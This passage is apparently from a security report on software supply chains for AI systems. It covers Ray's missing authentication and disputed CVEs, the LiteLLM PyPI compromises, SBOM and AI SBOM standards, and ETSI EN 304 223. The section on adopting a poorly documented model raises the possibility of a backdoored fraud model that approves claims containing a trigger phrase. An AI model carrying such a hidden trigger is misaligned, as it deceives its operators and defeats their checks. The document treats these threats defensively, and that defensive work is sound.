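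### How far to trust the numbers

The evidence for the attacks is good because it includes commands, attack code and accounts that two hosting companies removed, but the evidence for the totals is much weaker.

In 2024, Oligo Security reported "thousands" of compromised servers and "hundreds" of compromised clusters. Both can be true, since a cluster contains many servers, but when TechTarget asked about the scale, Oligo's researchers said only that there were many vulnerable machines. Oligo also valued the computing power that attackers might have captured at almost a billion dollars. That estimate reflects the rental price of such machines, which could reach $858,480 a year for one, rather than the victims' losses.

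Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed servers in 2025 at "over 200,000" in one place and "more than 230,000" in another. The data come from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the company had confirmed only "a portion" of the total as vulnerable or compromised. The growth figures also conflict. The article compares the new total with "the few thousand" of 2024, but a caption calls the increase tenfold, which implies a starting figure of about 20,000.

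Oligo Security sells software that detects such attacks, and the 2025 article ends with an offer of a demonstration. The company therefore has a reason to prefer large numbers, though this doesn't make the article's findings false. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, is not an independent check because it relies on Oligo Security's first report.

### What Ray has changed

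On 21 November 2025, three days after the second report, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. Every machine and user of a cluster must present a token, which is a secret string. Saglam called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security, a clear change of tone from 2023.

The post also described the feature as "opt-out", which would mean that it was on from the start. In fact users had to turn it on, and Saglam still called it "opt-in" in August 2026. Ray's documentation sets out a gradual change to the default, and Ray's development documentation describes the last step:

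| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| 2.52.0 (November 2025) | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 | On by default when a program starts a new cluster on the user's own machine. A head node started by hand without a token still runs unprotected, with a warning |
| 2.61 | On by default for all clusters. A head node without a token refuses to start |

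The pace is slow because once authentication is on, a machine without the right token can't join the cluster, so an unprepared upgrade can stop a company's work. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the user adds encryption. The documentation still warns against putting a cluster directly on the internet without encryption, so Anyscale's old advice about networks remains valid.

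Network isolation alone did not protect Ray from a related flaw. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to send commands to Ray on the same laptop, even if Ray accepted no connections from other machines. Anyscale treated this as a real vulnerability because the web page was outside the trusted boundary, and fixed it in Ray 2.52.0. CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 17 August 2026. Saglam notes that token authentication would have stopped the attack, because a web page can't read or guess the token.

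It is also becoming harder to tell what Anyscale counts as a vulnerability. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) records another flaw, fixed in Ray 2.54.0, that let a web page or someone on the same network delete jobs without logging in. If everyone on the network is trusted, only an outsider's web page should count as a threat, but the record includes both.

### A second CVE, rejected within a week

The dispute resumed as soon as Ray added authentication. On 26 November 2025, VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers, published CVE-2025-34351 because Ray 2.52.0 left the new authentication switched off. VulnCheck credited the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and scored the flaw 9.3.

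By 2 December VulnCheck had withdrawn the record at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* gives as the reason that this was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model". According to a later addition, the number also conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. Rejection has a stronger effect than a dispute because NVD omits rejected records from its normal search results.

The overlap with the older record is a reasonable ground for rejection, since two numbers for one weakness cause confusion. The appeal to the vendor's security model is harder to defend. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, the version then in force, recommended that numbering authorities treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, and listed no exception for defaults that the vendor had documented.

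The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, keep the general recommendation but now let authorities exempt defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". Ray's default was well documented, but it is doubtful that it was widely known, given the experts who had never heard of it. The new rules also recommend counting any default that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability, so a similar case could still be decided either way.

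### What a supplier check has to include

Suppose two firms run the same version of Ray. One keeps it behind a firewall with authentication on, and the other has left its dashboard open to the internet. A scanner that compares version numbers will give both firms the same result. A clean scan shows only that the scanner's database has no matching entry for that version, so the component may still be unsafe in the way the firm has set it up.

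A provider therefore has to find out what each supplier assumes about where its component will run, usually from the security pages of the documentation, and test whether its installation meets those assumptions. For Ray, this means trying to reach the dashboard from outside the network and confirming that a job without a token fails. Anyscale offers a free tool for the first check. The provider should repeat both checks after each upgrade, since defaults change. Saglam also recommends checking installations that are easy to forget, such as old notebook environments and the system images used to start new machines.

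A supplier further downstream can do part of this work. Red Hat builds network isolation and authentication around Ray by default in OpenShift AI 3.0. Its customers get this protection without reading Ray's security page, but a firm that installs Ray directly has to set it up itself.

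## The LiteLLM compromise and component lists for AI systems

The developers of PyTorch and Ray introduced the flaws in those tools without meaning harm. In March 2026, however, criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM under the package's real name. LiteLLM is a popular gateway that connects AI systems to models from many companies. Anyone who installed the latest version on the morning of the release, as security advice usually recommends, risked exposing their passwords and access keys.

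### How the attackers got in

LiteLLM's developers test and publish each new version through an automated system called a build pipeline. One step ran Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), a group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the compromised version.

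In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) name three weaknesses that let the attack spread. The pipeline did not pin the scanner Trivy to a specific version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the malicious scanner could read.

The attackers then uploaded their own versions to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python users install packages. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed it would have seen nothing wrong. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later.

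FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module, whereas version 1.82.8 added a type of file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough. Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys to other machines and similar secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. On Kubernetes clusters, the malware also tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

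### How users found out

The attack came to light because of a bug in the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that a plugin for the programming tool Cursor had brought in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. The malicious file started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until the machine crashed. An engineer traced the cause with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and FutureSearch alerted PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers.

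Other users had trouble getting information. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and someone with access to the owner's account closed the discussion. PyPI eventually received 13 reports and quarantined the package.

The published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
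| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

The longest figure comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and is probably the most reliable, because PyPI runs the registry. Its timeline puts the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, but according to FutureSearch, the quarantine was already in place by then. The longer period also explains most of the difference in downloads. For a provider checking its own machines, the cautious choice is the even wider window in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which warns anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

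### Who was affected

The compromise mainly affected people and automated systems that installed the newest available version of LiteLLM. Users of its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs) were unaffected, because that image installs fixed versions of its dependencies. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were also unaffected.

Many of those affected had not chosen LiteLLM themselves but had installed another package that depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version rules that allowed the malicious releases. A rule such as `litellm>=1.80` accepts any version from 1.80 onward, while `litellm==1.80.0` accepts only that version. The analysis covered only direct dependencies, so the number of exposed packages was higher.

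The number of organisations that lost data is less certain. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. But SC Media notes that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed, and that CloudSEK says they need independent verification. Download counts are not much more reliable, since one pipeline may install the same package many times a day.

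The best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes it as the first organisation to confirm officially that the LiteLLM compromise had led to a breach. Mercor confirmed this after the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* quotes a statement in which Mercor called itself one of thousands of affected firms. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The AI companies were three steps downstream of Trivy, through Mercor and LiteLLM.

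### The second compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, began signing its Docker images and switched to short-lived publishing credentials. Seven months later, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the new attack to a master key that the company had accidentally published in May.

The company noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file, but never revoked the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the key opened an internal tool for running AI agents. From there, the attacker obtained a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. On 21 October the project's release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company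 Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials.

FutureSearch had argued in March that short-lived publishing credentials would have prevented the first attack. That is probably true, but such credentials offer little protection against someone who controls the pipeline that uses them. The official Docker image was no longer safe either, because the October release also reached LiteLLM's container registries.

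### Why a vulnerability check finds nothing

A provider that looked up LiteLLM 1.82.8 in a vulnerability database on the morning of 24 March would have found no entry. OSV's later record, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), cites FutureSearch's article and LiteLLM's own notice, so it could only have been written after someone discovered the attack.

A malicious release differs from a known vulnerability mainly in when it does damage. A vulnerable component usually works as intended until somebody attacks it, which gives the provider some time to read the vulnerability record and install a fix. A malicious release does its damage when it is installed or first run. Updating afterwards doesn't undo the theft, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

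The two problems also call for opposite habits. The newest version is generally the safest protection against known vulnerabilities, but it is the most dangerous one if an attacker has just published it. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. It compares the malicious downloads with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute:

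119,000 ÷ (152 minutes × 1,700) ≈ 46%

PyPI recommends lock files and cooldowns. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, so a rebuild installs the same files. A cooldown makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, such as three days. Either would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, which lasted only a few hours.

A cooldown also delays security fixes. Attackers targeted the Langflow flaw within a day, so a user who waited three days to install the fix would have been exposed for at least two of them. PyPI therefore advises combining the delay with a vulnerability scanner, and notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security fixes by default. A cooldown works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Researchers do scan new packages for PyPI, but FutureSearch discovered the March attack only because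 it had installed the package.

### What an SBOM records

When news of either problem breaks, a provider needs to know quickly which of its products contain the component, and in which version. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to provide this information. The current international baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July with 17 partner organisations, including Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. It replaces a 2021 list and creates no legal duty, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires many manufacturers to draw up an SBOM.

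The baseline has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, date and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component:

- its name, version and producer
- an identifier that databases recognise, such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6`
- a hash of the file, and the method used to calculate it
- the licence
- the other components that it needs or that need it

The 2021 version called only for a product's top-level dependencies. The new one also calls for the dependencies of those dependencies, and FutureSearch's copy of LiteLLM was one of these. Under the guidance, an SBOM's author should state whether any missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

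### What an AI SBOM adds

An ordinary SBOM can list PyTorch and LiteLLM, but it has no obvious place for the model's training data or the older model the provider adapted. CISA's document adds no fields for AI and refers readers to guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), published on 12 May. The guidance develops an outline from June 2025, which BSI also hosts as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*.

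The G7 guidance groups 50 items into seven clusters. For a model, the items include its version, producer, licence, training methods, a hash of the weights and the earlier models it came from. For a dataset, they include its origin, licence, hash and whether it contains sensitive data. Other items cover the hardware, the security measures and the outside services the system sends data to. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a file format.

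The two dominant formats in practice are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added separate profiles for AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), written by some of the profiles' designers, describes how they were developed. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, because it preferred a short list that developers would fill in. CycloneDX treats a model as one more type of component. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for automatically checking AI SBOMs, shows where the model and data information would go in CycloneDX.

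| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX | G7 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | File format | File format | Voluntary list of contents |
| Models | AI profile with five required fields | Component of the type "machine-learning-model", with a model card attached | 13 items |
| Training data | Dataset profile with six required fields | Separate component of the type "data" | 10 items |
| Common use | Licences and origin | Vulnerability management | Agreeing what to ask suppliers for |

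According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, CycloneDX is more commonly used than SPDX to match components against vulnerability databases. A provider mainly concerned about where its data came from may prefer SPDX. CISA advises organisations to accept either.

The G7 list is less precise than the formats. For several items, including training methods and known vulnerabilities, a link to a web page is enough. A program can't reliably compare that page with a database, and such comparisons are the main reason for having a machine-readable list.

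The extra fields would help most with AI-specific problems. If researchers found that someone had poisoned a public dataset, a provider could search its AI SBOMs for every model trained on that dataset. The fields would not have helped with the LiteLLM compromise, because LiteLLM is an ordinary software package.

### A worked check

The small firm from the first section sells insurers an assistant for answering customers' questions. On 23 March 2026 it generates an SBOM for the server that runs the assistant and another for the machine it uses to train the model. The two SBOMs list 150 components in total, and the firm's engineers chose nine of them. The firm, its set-up and the totals are invented, but the vulnerabilities are real. A real scan of these versions would return more than the six matches below.

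| Component | Known vulnerability | Exploitable here? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.11.0, server | CVE-2025-62164: malformed data in a request can crash the server or possibly run code | Yes, customers' software sends requests to it | Patch |
| PyTorch 2.8.0, server | CVE-2026-24747: a crafted model file can corrupt memory | No, the server loads only a safetensors file | No action |
| PyTorch 2.5.1, training | CVE-2025-32434: a model file can run code despite the restricted mode | Only if someone opens a file from outside | Accept until 30 April |
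| PyTorch 2.5.1, training | CVE-2026-24747 | Only if someone opens a file from outside | Accept until 30 April |
| Ray 2.49.2, training | CVE-2023-48022: no login (disputed) | Yes, anyone on the office network can submit jobs | Replace |
| Ray 2.49.2, training | CVE-2025-62593: a web page can send commands to Ray | Yes, staff browse the web on this machine | Replace |

The firm patches vLLM first, because outsiders can reach it. The fix, version 0.11.1, has been public since 2025, so a three-day cooldown doesn't delay it.

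The server's copy of PyTorch contains a vulnerable function that the product never uses. The insurers may run their own scan, find the same match and ask about it. The firm can answer with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice that names the product, the vulnerability and one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. Here the status is "not affected", and the stated reason is that the product never runs the vulnerable code. PyTorch's developers couldn't write this statement because they don't know how the firm loads its model. If an engineer later switches to a model in pickle format, the statement becomes false, so the firm has to review it with each release.

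On the training machine, the firm opens only model files that it saved itself. Upgrading PyTorch would interrupt a training run, so the firm accepts both flaws for five weeks, bans outside model files on that machine and records who made the decision. CVE-2025-32434 is rated critical and would normally call for faster action, so the delay is reasonable only while the ban holds.

Ray is easier to deal with because the firm trains on one machine and doesn't need a tool for managing a cluster. It switches to PyTorch's own training functions and removes Ray. The firm would have missed the first Ray entry if its scanner had ignored disputed records.

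Of the six matches, the firm has dismissed one, patched one, removed two and accepted two for a limited time. It then generates new SBOMs, because an upgrade often changes other packages.

### The same list a day later

The server's SBOM also includes LiteLLM 1.82.6, because an agent tool requires `litellm>=1.80`. When news of the attack breaks on 24 March, the firm searches both lists for LiteLLM. Within a minute it knows that the server has LiteLLM, which tool brought it in, and that the version is older than the malicious ones. It can also compare the hash in the SBOM with the hashes LiteLLM published for the releases it had checked and found clean.

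The server is therefore safe, but the firm's other systems may have been exposed. If an automated test ran at 11:00 that morning and used the version rules instead of the lock file, it would have installed 1.82.8 and exposed every credential available to the test. The SBOM would not show this, because it describes a finished release and the test environment disappeared when the test ended. The firm therefore also has to search its build logs and its engineers' laptops. LiteLLM's notice included user-contributed scripts that search build logs on GitHub and GitLab for the two versions.

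LiteLLM's own SBOM would have had a similar gap, because CISA's baseline covers the components that make up a piece of software, and Trivy, which was used to check LiteLLM, was not one of its components. A provider that wants to know about such tools has to keep a separate inventory of its build pipeline and pin the versions of the tools in it too.

The stored list also helps with flaws discovered later. The check on 23 March could not have found the Starlette flaw, which became public two months later. Once it was public, the firm could search its stored SBOMs and find Starlette among vLLM's dependencies without examining the server again.

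### How complete the lists are

All of this depends on a complete and correct list. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest test of AI SBOMs. The researchers used an OWASP tool to generate an AI SBOM for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, then scored its completeness with the tool's own system. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7.

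The score adds up five categories. Each category earns its maximum points multiplied by the share of its fields that have an entry. The averages give:

| Category | Average share present | Maximum points | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 100% | 20 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 40% | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic model details | 81.75% | 20 | 16.4 |
| Model card | 19.51% | 30 | 5.9 |
| External links | 68.02% | 10 | 6.8 |

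These points come to about 57. The tool deducts 5% when five or more important fields are missing, which gives 54.2, so nearly all the models probably lost that 5%. More than a third of the average score comes from format fields that the tool fills in itself and that were always present.

A licence appeared in 73% of the lists, training datasets in 39% and known technical limitations in 17%. Almost every list had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text, so a customer who checks only whether a field has an entry would be misled.

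Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. No list had an entry for intended use, although model cards often describe it, which suggests that the tool doesn't extract this information. They also measured only whether information was present, so a publisher that names the wrong dataset gets the same score as one that names the right one. The fields they report do not include a hash of the weights, which a provider would need to confirm that its model is the one on the list.

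Other tools try to collect information that public model pages lack. *AIGen* (2026) presents one for companies that train their own models. The tool takes records directly from systems such as MLflow, uses a language model to extract details from unstructured documents, and produces a component list in SPDX 3.0. This could fill many empty fields, but the language model can make mistakes, so someone would still have to check the list.

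Ordinary SBOMs have accuracy problems too. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites a study in which the generated lists consistently contained fewer components than the software did. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) points out that many evaluations count only components installed through a package manager, so a tool can get a perfect score even if it misses code that a developer copied in by hand. Providers can miss vulnerabilities when a component is left out or misidentified, and misidentification can also cause false alarms.

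### Whether anyone uses them

Critics often object that suppliers produce SBOMs to satisfy a customer or a regulator, and then nobody reads them. The agencies that promote SBOMs partly agree. CISA writes that an SBOM alone is "data about software components", and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AI SBOM alone is not enough to improve security. Both want organisations to connect SBOMs to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

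The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) documents support for AI SBOMs from CISA in 2023 and from the G7 countries in 2025 and 2026, but official support is not evidence that organizations use them. Rajbahadur and colleagues come closer to testing the value of AI SBOMs in practice, with ten interviews and a case study at a multinational company. They found the fields relevant and could automate some checks of third-party AI components. But they were evaluating a format they had helped to design, and they did not measure whether it sped up responses to attacks.

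The objection is strongest for lists that are kept only for compliance. A provider can test its own list by picking a component at random, asking staff which current products contain it and timing their answer. On 24 March, a firm that needed a day to find LiteLLM in its products left the attackers that long to use its credentials.

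## ETSI EN 304 223: the European baseline standard for AI security

The small firm in the worked check decided for itself which components to list, which flaws to accept and what to tell its customers. ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets common rules for such decisions. The standard is voluntary and covers the whole life of an AI system, from the decision to build it to the deletion of its data. Its publisher, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is one of three bodies the EU recognises as makers of European standards.

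### From a British code to a European standard

The text of the standard began in the United Kingdom. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall traces it to the guidelines for secure AI development that British and American agencies published in 2023. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where Hall works, developed those guidelines into a voluntary code of practice with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The department consulted internationally in 2024 and published the code in January 2025.

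In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles as the British code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) called it "indistinguishable" from the code at first glance and noted that ETSI had not mentioned the UK's role. ETSI then told the magazine that the two British bodies' work had been "foundational". The specification's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the British text.

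A committee within ETSI can approve a technical specification on its own, but a European Standard also needs a vote by national standards bodies. The approval procedure for EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted the standard. The provisions kept their numbers and almost all of their wording. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. This deadline does not bind companies.

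### Principles and roles

The 13 principles fall into five phases and contain 72 numbered provisions.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as function and performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate |
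| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation that claims to follow the standard has to meet every requirement that applies to it, but can depart from a recommendation that doesn't suit its system.

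Most duties fall on three roles. A *Developer* creates or adapts an AI model or system. A *System Operator* maintains one or puts it into use, either for itself or for customers under contract. A *Data Custodian* controls who may use the data and is responsible for its integrity. One organisation can have several roles. The firm that builds the insurers' assistant is a Developer, and also a System Operator if it hosts the assistant. The insurers are Data Custodians for their policy documents.

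End-users, such as the insurers' staff and customers, appear mainly as people whom the other groups have to inform. ETSI also names a fifth group, "affected entities", but defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. ETSI probably meant those that a system affects even though they don't use it.

None of the standard's roles clearly fits the maintainer of an ordinary software library. Starlette's maintainer created neither an AI model nor an AI system, so the standard places no duties on that person, even though AI products inherited the library's flaw. The Developers and System Operators who use such a library have to manage the risk themselves.

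### The provisions on components

The table lists the main provisions on third-party components and on sharing information about them. ETSI uses "external provider" to mean a supplier, such as a cloud company.

| Provision | Who | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | Developer or System Operator | Shall | Carry out a risk assessment and due diligence on any external component, covering AI-specific risks |
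| 5.1.2-7 | Developer or System Operator | Shall | Carry out due diligence on any external provider |
| | | Should | Ensure that the external provider follows the standard |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developer, then System Operator | Shall | Pass on AI security threats that the Developer can't resolve, first to System Operators and then to end-users |
| | | Should | Describe the risks, the possible impact and what to do |
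| 5.2.1-1 | All three roles | Shall | Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets and their interdependencies |
| 5.2.2-4 | Developer and System Operator | Shall | Publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy |
| 5.2.3-1 | Developer and System Operator | Shall | Follow secure software supply chain processes |
| 5.2.3-2 | System Operator | Shall | Be able to justify, with documentation, the use of any model or component that is not well documented or secured |
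| 5.2.3-2.1 | Developer and System Operator | Shall | Assess the risks of that model or component and have mitigating controls |
| 5.2.3-2.2 | System Operator | Shall | Share this documentation with end-users |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developer and System Operator | Shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.2.3-4 | System Operator | Shall | Tell end-users before updating a model |
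| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developer | Shall | Release hashes for model components that others receive |
| 5.4.1-1 | Developer | Shall | Provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators |
| | System Operator | Shall | Deliver the updates to end-users |

Almost every entry uses "shall", but the rest of the wording often gives firms a lot of discretion. For example, due diligence on components has to be "in line with their existing software development processes", so a firm with weak processes could carry out a weak check and still claim to comply.

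That provision also concerns AI-specific risks. A conventional vulnerability like Starlette's falls under the duty to follow secure software supply chain processes, but the standard does not define those processes. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025), the companion to the April specification, interprets both provisions more broadly. It counts operating systems, libraries and container images as components, and suggests scanning third-party components for known vulnerabilities daily. But the guide only offers examples, and organisations can meet the provisions in other ways.

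The provision on external providers requires a check but only recommends that the result be satisfactory. A firm that asks its cloud company for evidence, receives none and signs the contract anyway has not broken a mandatory requirement. This is realistic, since a small firm can't make Amazon or Microsoft adopt a standard. ETSI suggests that a small organisation in this position read the supplier's published documentation and record the findings on a wiki page.

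Only System Operators must justify using a poorly documented model, even though a Developer often chooses it. A firm that builds a system for the insurers to run would have to assess the model's risks and put controls in place. The insurers would then have to justify a choice they did not make, so they need the firm's reasons in writing before they accept the system.

The hash provision does not require a signature, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash beside it can defeat the check. ETSI's guide reduces this risk by suggesting that developers of open models publish the hash on the model hub, on their own website and in their code repository.

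The duty to provide updates applies only "where possible", which is sensible because a poisoned model may have no corrected version. A separate mandatory provision requires Developers to have contingency plans for such cases. In one of ETSI's examples, a customer's old platform can't run the new version of a fraud detection model, so the company isolates the system on the network and monitors it more closely.

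These duties all require passing information downstream. The disclosure policy gives outsiders a way to report flaws to the Developer or System Operator, but no provision requires either of them to report a flaw in a component to its maintainer. A firm that discovered a vulnerability in vLLM could warn its insurers, protect its own server and comply with the standard without telling vLLM's maintainers, leaving every other user exposed.

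### What security by design means in the standard

Several provisions apply before anyone chooses a component. An organisation deciding whether to create an AI system shall write down the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and how it will reduce them. ETSI's guide gives the example of a chatbot for simple summaries, where a small program built for that task may be enough and bring fewer risks than a large language model.

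Developers shall also manage the risks of functions the system doesn't need. If a customer service assistant works only with text but its model also accepts speech, the guide suggests blocking the speech functions. When an AI system connects to other software, Developers and System Operators shall give it only the permissions it needs. For the insurers' assistant, this could mean permission to open a claim but not to approve a payment.

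These provisions can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, which a database check can't do. But the standard has no general requirement for secure default settings. Its closest provision is for System Operators to give end-users guidance on configuration. Ray's documentation included such guidance, but many users did not follow it.

### Adopting a model with thin documentation

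Suppose the small firm wants to add a model that flags suspicious insurance claims. On a public hub it finds an open-weight model that performs better than its rivals but has no model card (a standard description of a model's purpose, training and limits). The publisher can't supply more details. ETSI's guide works through a similar case, in which a software company sells fraud detection for financial transactions. The firm and its figures below are invented, but most of the steps it takes follow the guide.

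The firm will train the model further on past claims and host it for the insurers, so the firm is both Developer and System Operator. The insurers' claims staff are the end-users.

**Justifying the choice.** ETSI's company chooses its undocumented model because it raises fewer false alarms, and records how it compares with the alternatives. The firm runs a similar test on 10,000 honest claims and 200 known frauds. The undocumented model flags 120 honest claims and catches 150 frauds, while the best documented alternative flags 310 honest claims and catches 148 frauds. The firm records frauds caught as well as false alarms, because a model that never flagged anything would raise no false alarms but catch no frauds. It also notes what it gives up by rejecting the alternative, mainly knowledge of the training data.

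To assess the risks, the company in ETSI's example scans the model for serialization attacks, which hide code in a model file, as in the PyTorch case. It also tests whether someone could avoid detection by slightly altering a transaction, and checks for legal problems. The firm does the same and, as an extra precaution, converts the weights to safetensors on an isolated machine.

These checks might still miss poisoned training data, which is the main danger of thin documentation. An attacker could have trained the model to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase, and the firm would be unlikely to try that phrase by chance. The standard requires Developers to record where they obtained public training data so they can check whether a reported poisoning affects them. The publisher left no such record, and the firm can document only the data it adds itself.

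To limit any damage, the company in ETSI's example first uses the model on low-risk cases and monitors it for unusual behaviour. It also hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing. This would be useful but is rarely possible. The firm starts with claims below €500 and has claims staff review a random sample of those the model did not flag, since a poisoned model would do its harm by failing to flag claims.

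The company in ETSI's example gives the users in its trial an accessible document that explains which model it chose, why, and what safeguards are in place, and asks them to report suspicious behaviour. It also has to tell the insurers that it can't rule out poisoning, because it can't resolve that threat.

The guide gives example deadlines of 48 hours for critical known vulnerabilities, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for low-risk ones. For model updates, it suggests at least a month's notice and a test version. These examples conflict if the update is an urgent security fix. The standard requires only that the notice come before the update, so the firm's contracts can set a day's notice for urgent fixes and a month's for other updates.

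The standard prescribes no format for evidence. The following records would cover the provisions in the earlier table:

| Record | Contents | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Component file | Source, version, licence and hash of the model; questions to the publisher and its replies | 5.1.2-4 |
| Supplier review | The cloud company's answers or published documents, with the firm's conclusions | 5.1.2-7 |
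| Inventory entry | The model, its libraries and the services that depend on it | 5.2.1-1 |
| Decision note | Test results for each candidate, reasons for the choice and who approved it | 5.2.3-2 |
| Risk assessment | Scan results, remaining risks, controls and a review date | 5.2.3-2.1 |
| Evaluation history | The test set and the scores of every version | 5.2.3-3 |
| Scan and patch log | Each known vulnerability, the decision and the date of the fix | 5.2.3-1, 5.4.1-1 |
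| Notices to insurers | Explanation of the choice, unresolved threats, planned model updates and security patches, all dated | 5.1.3-2, 5.2.3-2.2, 5.2.3-4, 5.4.1-1 |
| Public pages | Disclosure policy, and hashes of any model files the insurers receive | 5.2.2-4, 5.2.4-1.2 |

The decision note and the risk assessment are the most useful of these if something goes wrong. If someone reports a year later that the model is poisoned, these two documents show what the firm knew, which claims it exposed and which safeguards it relied on.

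### How an assessor would test conformity

From these records, an assessor can see what the firm did, but not whether it was enough. ETSI's guide does not cover the verification of conformity. A separate document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to evaluate AI systems against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK.

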